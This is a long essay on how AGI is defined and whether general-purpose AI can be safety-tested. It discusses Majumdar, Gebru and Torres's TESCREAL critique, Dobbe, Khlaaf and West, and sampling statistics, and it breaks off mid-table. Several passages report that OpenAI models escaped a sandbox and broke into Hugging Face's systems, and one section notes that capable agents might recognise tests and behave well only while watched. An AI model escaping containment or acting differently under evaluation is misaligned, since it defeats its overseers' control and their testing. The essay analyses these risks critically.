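The meaning of "human-level" depends on which people evaluators choose for the comparison. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, adds that people aren't general either, because their abilities suit the environments and cultures they grew up in. Requiring a system to solve every problem is no better, because some problems are provably beyond any computer, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. If the definition leaves those problems out, it depends entirely on which problems remain.

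Majumdar's remedy is to treat AGI as a relation. The bare statement "A is AGI" becomes

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

- T is a family of tasks.
- μ is a probability distribution over those tasks, giving how often each one comes up.
- Π is the rule for scoring performance.
- B is a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools.

Majumdar argues that without these four, a claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false. By that standard, Huang's post is neither true nor false, like the statement "Leeds is 200 miles away" when no starting point is given.

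Majumdar also argues that even a fully specified claim is fragile. Suppose AGI requires a score of at least 0.8 on 95% of tasks, and a system scores 0.9 on 95% of tasks and zero on the rest, so it just qualifies. If users' needs change slightly, and the tasks it fails grow from 5% to 6% of the total, it no longer qualifies. Majumdar uses the term "cliff set" for a group of tasks like these, where performance collapses and which a tiny shift can make relevant.

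But in this example the system's average score has only fallen from 0.855 to 0.846, so it is almost exactly as useful as before, even though its label has changed. Any pass mark has this effect on candidates close to it. The result is a good reason not to treat AGI as all-or-nothing, but it doesn't show that generality can't be measured. Majumdar does not deny that systems are becoming more capable.

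Majumdar's last result is that no computer program can certify AGI perfectly, approving every system that qualifies and none that doesn't. This follows from Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Majumdar infers that an AI could not safely improve itself by relying on its own certificate that each new version was still AGI. However, the theorem rules out a perfect method for all possible systems, and evaluators need only a reasonable estimate for the system they are testing. The theorem also applies to ordinary software, which companies still test, with imperfect results.

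### The values inside the definitions

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) raises a different objection. It argues that "intelligence", like "health", is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes something and evaluates it. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having.

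Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such decisions even in definitions that look purely technical. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues wanted to provide a neutral common language, but they left out physical tasks without explaining why. A test of whether a robot can make coffee is no harder to score than many tests of thinking. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the omission as ranking the mind above the body, and they expect it to influence which machines people build.

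Borrowing from psychology doesn't avoid the problem. Factor analysis can show that a common cause would explain the pattern in people's test scores, but it can't rule out other explanations. Critics also say that intelligence tests are circular, because psychologists validate them against other intelligence tests, and that they are unfair to disabled people and racial minorities. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect the same faults wherever AI researchers look for a machine equivalent of *g*.

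Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object most strongly to letting a definition of AGI settle what the field should aim for. AI researchers have treated human-level intelligence as a guiding goal since the Dartmouth proposal, but they argue that deciding which technologies are worth building is a political question. If only large companies decide, the outcome will reflect their power rather than a legitimate choice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people affected to help choose, which could lead to several goals instead of one.

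This is a serious argument about who should set the goal, and it would hold even if everyone agreed on a precise definition of AGI. It is a weaker argument against the concept itself. Doctors disagree about where health ends and illness begins, partly because their values differ, but a patient with pneumonia is still ill. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard value-laden assumptions as a flaw, as long as people make them openly. The argument does imply that no benchmark can settle by itself whether Astra is AGI, because someone first has to decide what should count.

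### What a vague term is good for

Many useful words have no sharp boundary. Children become adults gradually, but four-year-olds and forty-year-olds clearly differ, and lawmakers who need a line can draw one at 18. "AGI" can likewise describe a real difference. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Astra can draft a contract, lay out a circuit board and help to improve a theorem about prime numbers. Even Fletcher and Khan, who think the concept of AGI is a problem, say that the range of contexts in which a single system can perform plausibly has changed.

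The vagueness of "AGI" matters more when something has to happen once a system reaches it. Fletcher and Khan point out that the old agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft could reward delay and ambiguity about AGI even when the technology stayed the same. One solution is to replace the term with a criterion people can check. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI". He would say it had arrived once AI agents could get hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, by employers who didn't know they were AI. This specifies the share of work, which OpenAI's charter leaves open, but being hired doesn't show that an agent can do the job, since employers often hire people who turn out to be bad at it.

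### Whether arguments about AGI apply to systems already in use

If the argument from generality is sound, it has applied to ordinary chatbots since at least 2023, and denying that those chatbots are AGI does not refute it. AI companies would find it convenient if warnings about AGI applied only to future systems.

Arguments from superior capability need a system that can outdo the people trying to control it, though not necessarily at everything. A system that could break into almost any computer might be hard to contain even if it wrote screenplays badly. In July 2026, weeks before Brockman announced the AGI era, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that waiting for agreement about AGI would be a poor way to decide when to worry, though it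 doesn't show that such systems are uncontrollable.

OpenAI's safety framework relies on narrower thresholds, which the company can apply without deciding whether a model is AGI. Astra was the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that the model may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reported that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after concluding that Astra could reach that threshold.

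## Gebru and Torres's case against building general systems

The argument that generality itself makes a system unsafe comes from *The TESCREAL bundle*, a paper Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. Their engineering argument is that nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose. They also trace the wish to build AGI to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. The engineering argument could be sound even if the history were wrong, and vice versa.

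### Who they are

Gebru, an Ethiopian-born engineer of Eritrean descent, designed circuits before she worked on AI. She co-wrote a 2018 study that found racial and gender bias in facial recognition software, and co-founded Black in AI, according to Fortune (2022). MIT Technology Review (2020) credited her with methods for documenting and auditing AI models.

She later co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a paper now known as "Stochastic Parrots". According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), it warned about the financial costs and environmental harm of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. A stochastic parrot is a system that strings words together according to how likely they are, without understanding them. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it, and that December she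 left. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reported that the company had forced her out.

Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI from the perspective of the people it is most likely to harm. She wrote *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*. In 2026 she won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "alternative Nobel".

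The comparison of language models to parrots has become less convincing, since a model that disproves a conjecture experts had believed for decades is doing more than repeating likely phrases. But the argument about testing doesn't depend on that comparison, because a system with no stated purpose is equally hard to test whether or not it is intelligent.

Torres used to belong to the movement they now criticise. They worked for years on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanently ruined future. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 Truthdig discussion with Gebru, Torres said they left because they had begun reading scholars who weren't white men, found the movement's philosophical arguments weaker than they had hoped, and studied utopian movements that turned violent.

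### The argument from undefined scope

Engineers normally test a product against a description of what it is meant to do. Gebru told The Markup that she based *Datasheets for Datasets*, her proposal for documenting the data behind AI systems, on her experience as a circuit designer. Electronic components come with datasheets that state each component's function and operating limits.

The datasheet for a small resistor might give a resistance of 100 ohms and a power limit of 0.25 watts at temperatures up to 70 °C. The power that a resistor turns into heat is the voltage squared divided by the resistance, so this one reaches its limit at 5 volts (5² ÷ 100 = 0.25). The manufacturer can test this limit by putting 5 volts across a few thousand resistors in an oven at 70 °C for weeks and counting the failures. If an engineer connects one to 12 volts, it will produce 1.44 watts of heat, nearly six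 times the limit, and when it burns out, the datasheet will show that the engineer was at fault.

Without the datasheet, the manufacturer wouldn't know what voltage to apply, how hot to make the oven or what to count as a failure. Gebru and Torres think developers of general systems are in this position. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers need to know what it is for and the conditions in which people will use it.
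2. A system meant to do any task under any circumstances has no stated use and no stated conditions.
3. So engineers cannot appropriately test such a system for safety.
4. It is unsafe to build a system that nobody can appropriately test for safety.
5. So the attempt to build such a system is unsafe.

The abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, contrasts "undefined systems" like AGI with systems that have specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard principles. Gebru and Torres also apply their argument to products already on sale. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes their claim that the pursuit of AGI has produced present-day systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe".

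"Undefined" can mean that people disagree about what AGI is, or that an AGI would have no particular purpose. Gebru and Torres's argument needs only the second meaning. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows their paper closely, leads with the disagreement and sets four incompatible definitions side by side. But agreeing on a definition wouldn't give an AGI a purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten mental abilities are fairly precise, and a system that scored 100% on them would still come with no statement of what people would use it for.

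Gebru and Torres's example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022. Meta advertised it as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Users soon got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. The words "and more" illustrate an undefined scope, but the episode is weak evidence for their argument. Galactica also wrote nonsense in the style of scientific papers, which was close to its advertised job, and a narrow system that did that job as badly would have failed too.

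### Testing for harms instead of uses

The first premise is too strong. Toxicologists can measure what dose of a chemical kills a rat without knowing whether the chemical will go into paint or shampoo. AI developers likewise test whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, whatever customers want the model for. Such tests require a list of harms, which the developer can write without listing the uses.

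Gebru and Torres could answer that a chemical reaches people by only a few routes, such as skin, lungs and stomach, while the harm from a model's answer depends on what someone does with it. For example, a wrong number that does no harm in a pub quiz can kill a patient if it is used in a prescription. A list of harms will include the disasters its writers thought of but omit much of the ordinary damage. That seems right, and it means the premise holds better for everyday errors than for the catastrophes that worry most people who call AGI dangerous.

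### Computers are general too

People consider processors testable even though a processor can run any program that fits in its memory and its manufacturer doesn't know whether a customer will use it for payroll or computer games.

The best reply is that a chip's manufacturer promises only that it will carry out a fixed list of instructions, each with a correct result for every possible input. When users discovered in 1994 that Intel's Pentium chip got certain divisions slightly wrong, they didn't have to argue about what the right answers were. Whoever writes software for the chip, such as a payroll program, is responsible for making it do something useful and checking that it does so safely. A chatbot has no such list to determine the right response to "My chest hurts, should I wait until Monday?", and the person asking is often using the model directly, without a programmer who has adapted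 it to that use and checked that it's safe.

This reply rebuts the comparison, but it also shows that the real problem is the lack of a specification, not breadth. An AI system that had to write all its proofs in the proof-checking language Lean could work across much of mathematics and still have an exact standard of correctness. Most of what people ask chatbots for has no specification, and no amount of engineering skill will turn "give good advice" into one.

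### People get licences without being tested on everything

It seems unfair to demand more thorough testing of machines than society accepts for people. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then lets them drive for decades, and medical boards test doctors on a small sample of the cases they will see.

Statistics partly supports the objection. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of the situations it will meet, and an examiner tests it on *n* of them chosen at random. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 passes in a row, the examiner can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. This holds whether there are a million possible situations or a trillion, so the examiner doesn't have to test them all.

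But the examiner has to pick at random from the situations the system *will meet*, which requires knowing roughly what those are. A driving examiner knows this because the learner will drive on roads. A doctor's licence is likewise limited to medicine. If a system has no defined scope, there is no population of situations to sample from, and 3,000 passes on questions the developer chose are weak evidence of how the system will handle other people's questions. Majumdar similarly argued that a definition of AGI is incomplete until someone specifies how often each task comes up. This is the best version of Gebru and Torres's argument, and it doesn't depend on the number of tasks being large.

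A company could reply that it has records of what millions of customers ask, and can sample from those. This is an improvement, but the records exist only after release. They also go out of date, because people give a more capable model harder and riskier work.

Examiners also know from long experience which human abilities go together, so they can trust a learner driver who can reverse round a corner to recognise a dog. They have much less experience of this in machines. A fault in a popular model also appears in every copy at once, whereas a bad doctor harms only their own patients.

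### Setting the scope at deployment

The most serious objection is that someone can supply the missing scope later. A steelmaker doesn't know what its girders will hold up, but the architect does, and calculates the load for that building. Similarly, a hospital could use a general-purpose model only to draft discharge letters, test it on a few thousand past cases and have a doctor sign every letter. The hospital would then have a stated use and stated conditions, which is all the resistor's manufacturer had.

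Gebru and Torres have two good replies. First, the steelmaker does supply a datasheet giving the steel's strength, and the architect couldn't do the calculation without it. Someone who builds on a general-purpose model gets benchmark scores, which are a much poorer guide to how the model will behave in a new setting. Second, a system has to stay within its stated scope. A resistor's function is fixed, but a model that drafts discharge letters still has all its other abilities, and an instruction not to use them is only more text for it to process. External limits can also fail, as when OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face.

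These replies show that setting a scope for a general model is harder than setting one for steel, but not that it is impossible. Engineers would have to test how well it works. The replies also do not apply to a deployment in which separate software limits what the model can see and do. The objection is weakest for the products that Gebru and Torres have most in mind, the chatbots that companies offer to anyone for anything, because nobody has set a scope for those even at deployment.

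### Untested and dangerous

In the fourth step of the argument, "unsafe" means that nobody has good reason to think the system won't cause harm. In the same sense, it is unsafe to open a bridge to traffic if no engineer has inspected it, even though the bridge may be sound. The argument about scope shows at most that a general system is unsafe in this sense, and gives no estimate of how likely it is to hurt anyone.

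That may be enough for engineering practice, since the people who want to open the bridge should have to show that it will stand. But it limits what Gebru and Torres can conclude. Jaiswal reports them as saying that trying to build an "everything system" is inherently unsafe. If the danger comes from the missing scope, adding a scope removes it, and the system can keep its general ability. The argument supports only the narrower claim that offering a system for every purpose is inherently unsafe. It doesn't apply to building a system with wide abilities and releasing it only for stated, tested purposes, although few AI companies have shown much interest in limiting their releases this way.

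Some people whom Gebru and Torres would count among their opponents also doubt that tests can show a system is safe, but for a different reason. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, writing with others in *Science*, urged governments to plan for AI systems that cannot be safely tested. They worry that very capable agents might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. That problem would remain even if a system had a perfectly clear purpose.

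### The seven ideologies

If general systems can't be tested, why do so many researchers treat building one as an obvious goal? Gebru and Torres answer with a history of ideas. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, which Globaia's guide sets out in roughly the following way:

| Ideology | Central idea | Landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become smarter, healthier and eventually "posthuman" | An essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, 1957 |
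| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can expand without limit, driven by technology and free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon bring a rupture in human history | The word "singularitarian", 1991 |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
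| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter more than nearly anything happening today | Late 2010s |

The acronym began as a way to save space. Torres explained in Truthdig that in early drafts they had to keep describing how each person was connected to each movement. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in Extropianism, expected the singularity, knew the leading Cosmist, had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle.

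Longtermism turns these ideas into a reason to care about AGI above everything else. In one of Bostrom's estimates, the accessible universe could support 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital. If each counts as much as a person alive today, then lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth 10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰, or 10¹⁸, lives. That is more than a hundred million times the world's present population. By this arithmetic, the 1.3 billion people living in severe poverty count for very little in comparison. AGI might make this vast future possible or might end it, so it comes to look like the most important problem.

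People who held these views paid for much of the early work on AGI, and this is the best-documented part of the story. Globaia's guide lists more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, early backing for DeepMind from Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, and a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

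The ideologies explain less about who funds AGI now. Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, about 14 times Anthropic's first-year total. It had a commercial reason to want a share of a product with 100 million users, whether or not it held any theory about digital people. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs and may never have heard of them, but say the ideologies still drive the race by setting its goals. That was probably true in 2015, but by 2026 commercial competition could keep the race going without them.

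### The claimed descent from eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human "stock". In what Gebru and Torres call its first wave, eugenicists tried to get people with supposedly good traits to have more children and to stop others from having any. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a model. The second wave began late in the 20th century, once genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people's traits within one generation. Its supporters speak of individual choice and reject the coercion of the first wave.

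Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI back to eugenics through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, who popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Modern transhumanists adopted the aim of going beyond humanity, and other members of the bundle adopted transhumanism. Goertzel, who helped to give AGI its name, wanted "transhuman AGI". Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected a subtle connection and was surprised by how direct it was.

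Gebru and Torres also argue that old attitudes survived along with the old aim. They point to a preoccupation with IQ, leading figures who approvingly cite Charles Murray (best known for his claims about race and intelligence), and 1996 messages on the Extropians' mailing list that ranked races by intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only above 120. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on this analysis, adds that the promised utopia is for "all of humanity" in name only, because its idea of the human excludes Black people and other marginalised groups.

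Gebru and Torres's evidence about particular people is solid enough to be troubling, but their account of where AGI came from has gaps. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 already called for machines that could do the kinds of things only people could do, two years before Huxley's essay and decades before any organised transhumanist movement. Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a warning about war. Gebru says AI has always had eugenicist undertones, going back to the people who named the field, but that is a much looser connection than the direct one she describes in Goertzel's case.

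### Why origins don't settle the question of safety

Galton also introduced the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity. A medical researcher who uses them today to find out whether a drug works is not doing eugenics, and the method's origins don't make the drug any less safe. Whether AGI is dangerous likewise depends on what the system does, how people use it and whether anyone can control it, not on where the goal of building it came from.

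Gebru and Torres don't have to deny this. They use the testing argument to argue that the project is unsafe, and the history to explain why people pursue it anyway. A belief's history can also weaken the case for it without refuting it. If people expect AGI to bring utopia mainly because they absorbed that expectation from a movement, their agreement is poor evidence that it's true. The same goes for expecting extinction, though in both cases the arguments still have to be examined.

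An idea's origins are a good reason to check it for inherited assumptions. A definition of AGI built on IQ-like tests, for example, might carry over old ideas about whose abilities count, which was Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint about borrowing from psychology. In a later position paper, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue against the emphasis on AGI, saying that it gets in the way of choosing research goals for good reasons. That argument does not depend on any view about Huxley.

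### Brennan's criticism

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label has some use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. They disagree about almost everything that matters for policy, but both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology and that minds descended from ours can and should spread through space. People who hold these assumptions often don't notice them. Brennan compares them to the belief that voters should choose their leaders, which both American parties share and a medieval peasant would notice at once.

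Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as shared beliefs, as if anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies accepts the rest. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres's answer, judging by the Truthdig discussion, is that the optimists and the pessimists want much the same utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That may be true of many prominent figures, but this difference leads the pessimists to want to stop building AGI and the optimists to want to build it faster. The shared label hides this disagreement, which matters most to anyone asking whether AGI is safe to build.

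Brennan also thinks Torres takes thought experiments too literally. Philosophers discuss whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify killing people now, but they generally treat a "yes" as a paradox to be solved. People who work on AI risk don't usually rely on tiny probabilities. They think advanced AI is likely to arrive this century and quite likely to go wrong. If they are right, the eight billion people alive now are reason enough to worry, without counting 10⁵⁸ future people. Brennan therefore thinks the dispute is about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

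That goes slightly too far, because philosophy influences how much people are willing to risk. Bostrom argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably bring doom, but that people should still build an aligned one. The second claim depends heavily on how good he thinks the future could be. But Brennan is right on the main point, that one has to study AI to learn whether advanced AI will escape control.

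Much of the rest of the essay attacks Torres's own politics, particularly their calls to slow or halt technological innovation and to end economic growth. Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need intensive care. That's a fair question for Torres, but it has no bearing on whether the seven ideologies influenced AGI research. Brennan responds almost entirely to Torres's writing and doesn't address the testing argument.

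### Harms in the present

Gebru and Torres also accuse the companies of already doing harm, regardless of what they eventually build. Jaiswal groups these charges under resource use, accountability and the language of safety.

A model meant for everything needs far more data and computing power than a model for one task, and communities already suffering from climate change bear much of the environmental harm. The size of the datasets also makes the testing problem worse, because nobody can check everything in them. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. The promise of general systems can also lead investors to stop funding narrow ones that work. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors had backed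 out because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the large models performed poorly in those languages.

Gebru and Torres's complaint about accountability is that describing software as a thinking being draws attention away from the people who make it and work on it. Time reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Gebru told Time that many people like to picture a sentient machine with "no humans involved". She and Torres think talk of safety has a similar effect, because a company that says it is protecting humanity from a future catastrophe can call itself an AI safety organisation while it sells unsafe products.

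These charges are serious, but most of them don't show that a general system is inherently unsafe. OpenAI could have paid the Kenyan workers ten times as much and built the same model. Energy use and undocumented data are more closely tied to generality, because breadth has so far required enormous scale, though better methods could change that.

Hanna and Bender take the point about accountability further in *The Myth of AGI*. Bender co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" with Gebru, and in *The AI Con* she and Hanna divide the industry's enthusiasts into "boosters", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect extinction, as KQED explained. They consider "AGI" a sales term that refers to no particular technology. Taken strictly, that would undercut the claim that AGI is unsafe, because the claim would be about nothing. Gebru and Torres avoid this problem by directing their argument at existing products.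 Their position is the stronger one in 2026 because, although the term is still vague, companies sell systems that can draft contracts, run software and prove theorems, and they sell them for every purpose.

### Extinction warnings and company liability

Gebru's criticism became more pointed in the autumn of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems and when their executives warned of catastrophe. In an interview with WIRED that Moskovitz (2026) quoted in September, she asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When one does collapse, she said, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Chinese news outlet, similarly wrote in the headline of an October interview with her that "the model got out of control" must not become a company's excuse.

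On 29 September, executives of the leading companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying for "self-policing" so that courts would not hold them liable under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

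Gebru described the motive in more detail to Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*. She hears executives saying that AI will bring utopia if they control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. Musk's record fits this well. He warned about AI after Google bought DeepMind and then helped to found OpenAI, and in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause and started his own AI company within months. Gebru's account of the companies' finances is less convincing. She told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were playing up the danger because they planned to sell shares to the public, and then that they were using the danger as an excuse not to sell them. Neither selling shares nor holding back is evidence for the motive if it would explain both.

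People who fear extinction have answered such criticism. Gebru told Duran that in 2015 she asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he replied that it would not kill every human but AI could. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Tegmark's remark is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do, because most people will have to live with present harms whether or not extinction is likely.

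The AI researcher David Krueger gave a better answer in his own appearance on Democracy Now! He said the break-ins were to be expected because developers understand their models so little and have such primitive ways of controlling them. "We just don't know how to build it safely," he said. "End of story." His reading of the incidents is closer to Gebru's than it sounds, since both think the companies are releasing things they don't understand and neither accepts that the models' behaviour was bad luck.

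Some of the warnings also go against the companies' interests. Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that governments should make creating superintelligence a crime, as building a nuclear bomb is. Such a law would end the leading companies' main ambition, so it's hard to see his proposal as marketing. Gebru's theory also doesn't easily explain the warnings of scientists such as Yoshua Bengio. She told the Truthdig audience that he had not been part of the bundle and that she was puzzled by his sudden alarm. She suggested that he might want to feel important, but he may simply have found the arguments convincing.

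Her point about liability still holds. One can blame the builder and also believe that a machine can act on its own, though the bridge comparison suggests one must choose. The law has long held owners liable for dog bites, even though the dog decides to bite. Similarly, a court could hold OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face break-in even if its models had chosen every step themselves. A company that truly believed its product might go out of control would have even more reason to expect to pay damages when it did.

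## How far a general system can be tested in practice

Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system that has no stated purpose. Industries where mistakes can kill people, such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, have fairly settled ideas about what a proper test is. Developers of general models have borrowed some of these industries' methods and replaced others with tests of their own.

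### How engineers show that a product is safe

For a pump that drips a drug into a patient's vein, engineers begin with hazard analysis. They list the accidents they want to prevent, such as an overdose, and look for everything that could cause one, from a stuck motor to a nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and trace the combinations of faults that would cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take each part in turn and work out what would happen if it failed.

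They then turn the hazards into requirements. For example, the pump must stop if the flow rises 10% above the programmed rate. They also state the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the requirements must hold. For the pump, these might be adult wards, a list of approved drugs and nurses who have had the training.

Engineers verify a product by checking that it meets its safety specification, and validate it by checking that it does its job in real conditions without unacceptable risk, as Khlaaf and West (2025) explain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. A hospital pump can pass verification if it stops at exactly the specified flow, but fail validation if tired nurses keep missing the decimal point on its keypad.

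The manufacturer may then combine everything into a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the product is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Regulators often base their approval on the safety case.

"Acceptably" refers to a threshold that somebody has to set before the argument can begin. Khlaaf and West trace the practice of setting one to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about one chance in 10,000 of dying each year, which he thought was roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought engineers should estimate risks and a democratic society should decide how much risk to take.

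### Dobbe's "oxymoron"

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied these ideas to general-purpose models. He was replying to the first International AI Safety Report, which had found that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. In the heading of his conclusion, Dobbe calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron.

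Dobbe mainly argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who use it, their procedures and the organisation around them. Developers can test a model by itself only for reliability, meaning how consistently it produces the right output. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe shows that neither reliability nor safety guarantees the other. A very accurate face recognition system helps a government that wants to persecute a minority. A weather model can be wrong quite often without making flying unsafe, because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for surprises. So engineers have to start from the setting, decide what safety requires there, and then work out what they need from each component. They can't do this for a general-purpose model, because it has no particular setting.

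Dobbe also points to what software engineers call the curse of flexibility. Software isn't limited by its materials, as a bridge is by the strength of steel, so developers keep adding functions, and patch the resulting faults with more software, until they no longer understand the design. In Leveson's view, the worst problems arise when no one knows what a program is meant to do, or even what it must avoid doing. Dobbe thinks generative AI is the extreme case, since even its developers can't explain how it works inside. Companies that build products on someone else's model understand it even less, and the model's developer knows little about those companies' users.

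The main argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the heading. A program that reads X-rays isn't safe in isolation either, nor is a scalpel, so the argument is not specific to general systems. The weather example gives some grounds for optimism. If an airline can fly safely with unreliable forecasts, a hospital might be able to work safely with an unreliable general model, provided its procedures catch the errors. The curse of flexibility affects general systems more severely, but it makes them difficult to analyse, not a contradiction in terms. Dobbe answers the question of whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe with "In some ways, yes", then discusses the limits that people should put on their use.

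### Benchmarks as evidence for military use

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, make a related argument about defence. AI companies offer general models for intelligence analysis, surveillance and choosing targets, and both the companies and some governments assess these models with general benchmarks. Khlaaf and West say that such scores can't show that a system is safe for any of these jobs.

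They compare this with aircraft certification, in which an aviation authority approves a particular design against requirements for the conditions in which it will fly. No authority has a test for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a model's score on a set of puzzles is poor evidence of how well it will pick out a military target. Khlaaf and West report that the Israeli military used general models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models were inaccurate in Arabic. A score averaged over many languages would hide that weakness.

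A model that does well on hundreds of tasks will often have the skill to do the next one. But safety thresholds concern rare failures, which ordinary benchmarks hardly detect. Suppose one system makes an error in 1% of messages and another in 0.01%. On a benchmark of 100 messages, the first has a 37% chance of a perfect score and the second a 99% chance, so the benchmark could easily fail to distinguish them.

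Two of Khlaaf and West's supporting claims are weaker. They write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, but the proofs of 2026 have contradicted this. Their argument does not depend on this claim, because it is enough that nobody can predict where a model will fail. They also reject average human performance as a standard of safety because AI systems fail differently from people. That seems too strict for jobs that people already do. An army is better off with an AI translator that makes fewer serious mistakes than its human translators, even if its officers have to learn to look for new kinds of mistake.

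### What a clean record proves

Randomly chosen tests can't show that a system will never fail, but a clean record puts a ceiling on how often it will. The ceiling is the failure rate *p* at which the system would have only a 5% chance of passing all *n* tests:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

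After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the system's failure rate is 0.1%. If people then use the system a billion times, that bound is compatible with anywhere from zero to a million failures.

Khlaaf and West reproduce a scale of "safety integrity levels", which engineers use for protective functions such as an emergency shut-off. Each level limits how often the function may fail when needed. The last column below applies the 3/*n* rule to the more lenient end of each range.

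| Level | Permitted failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 30 |
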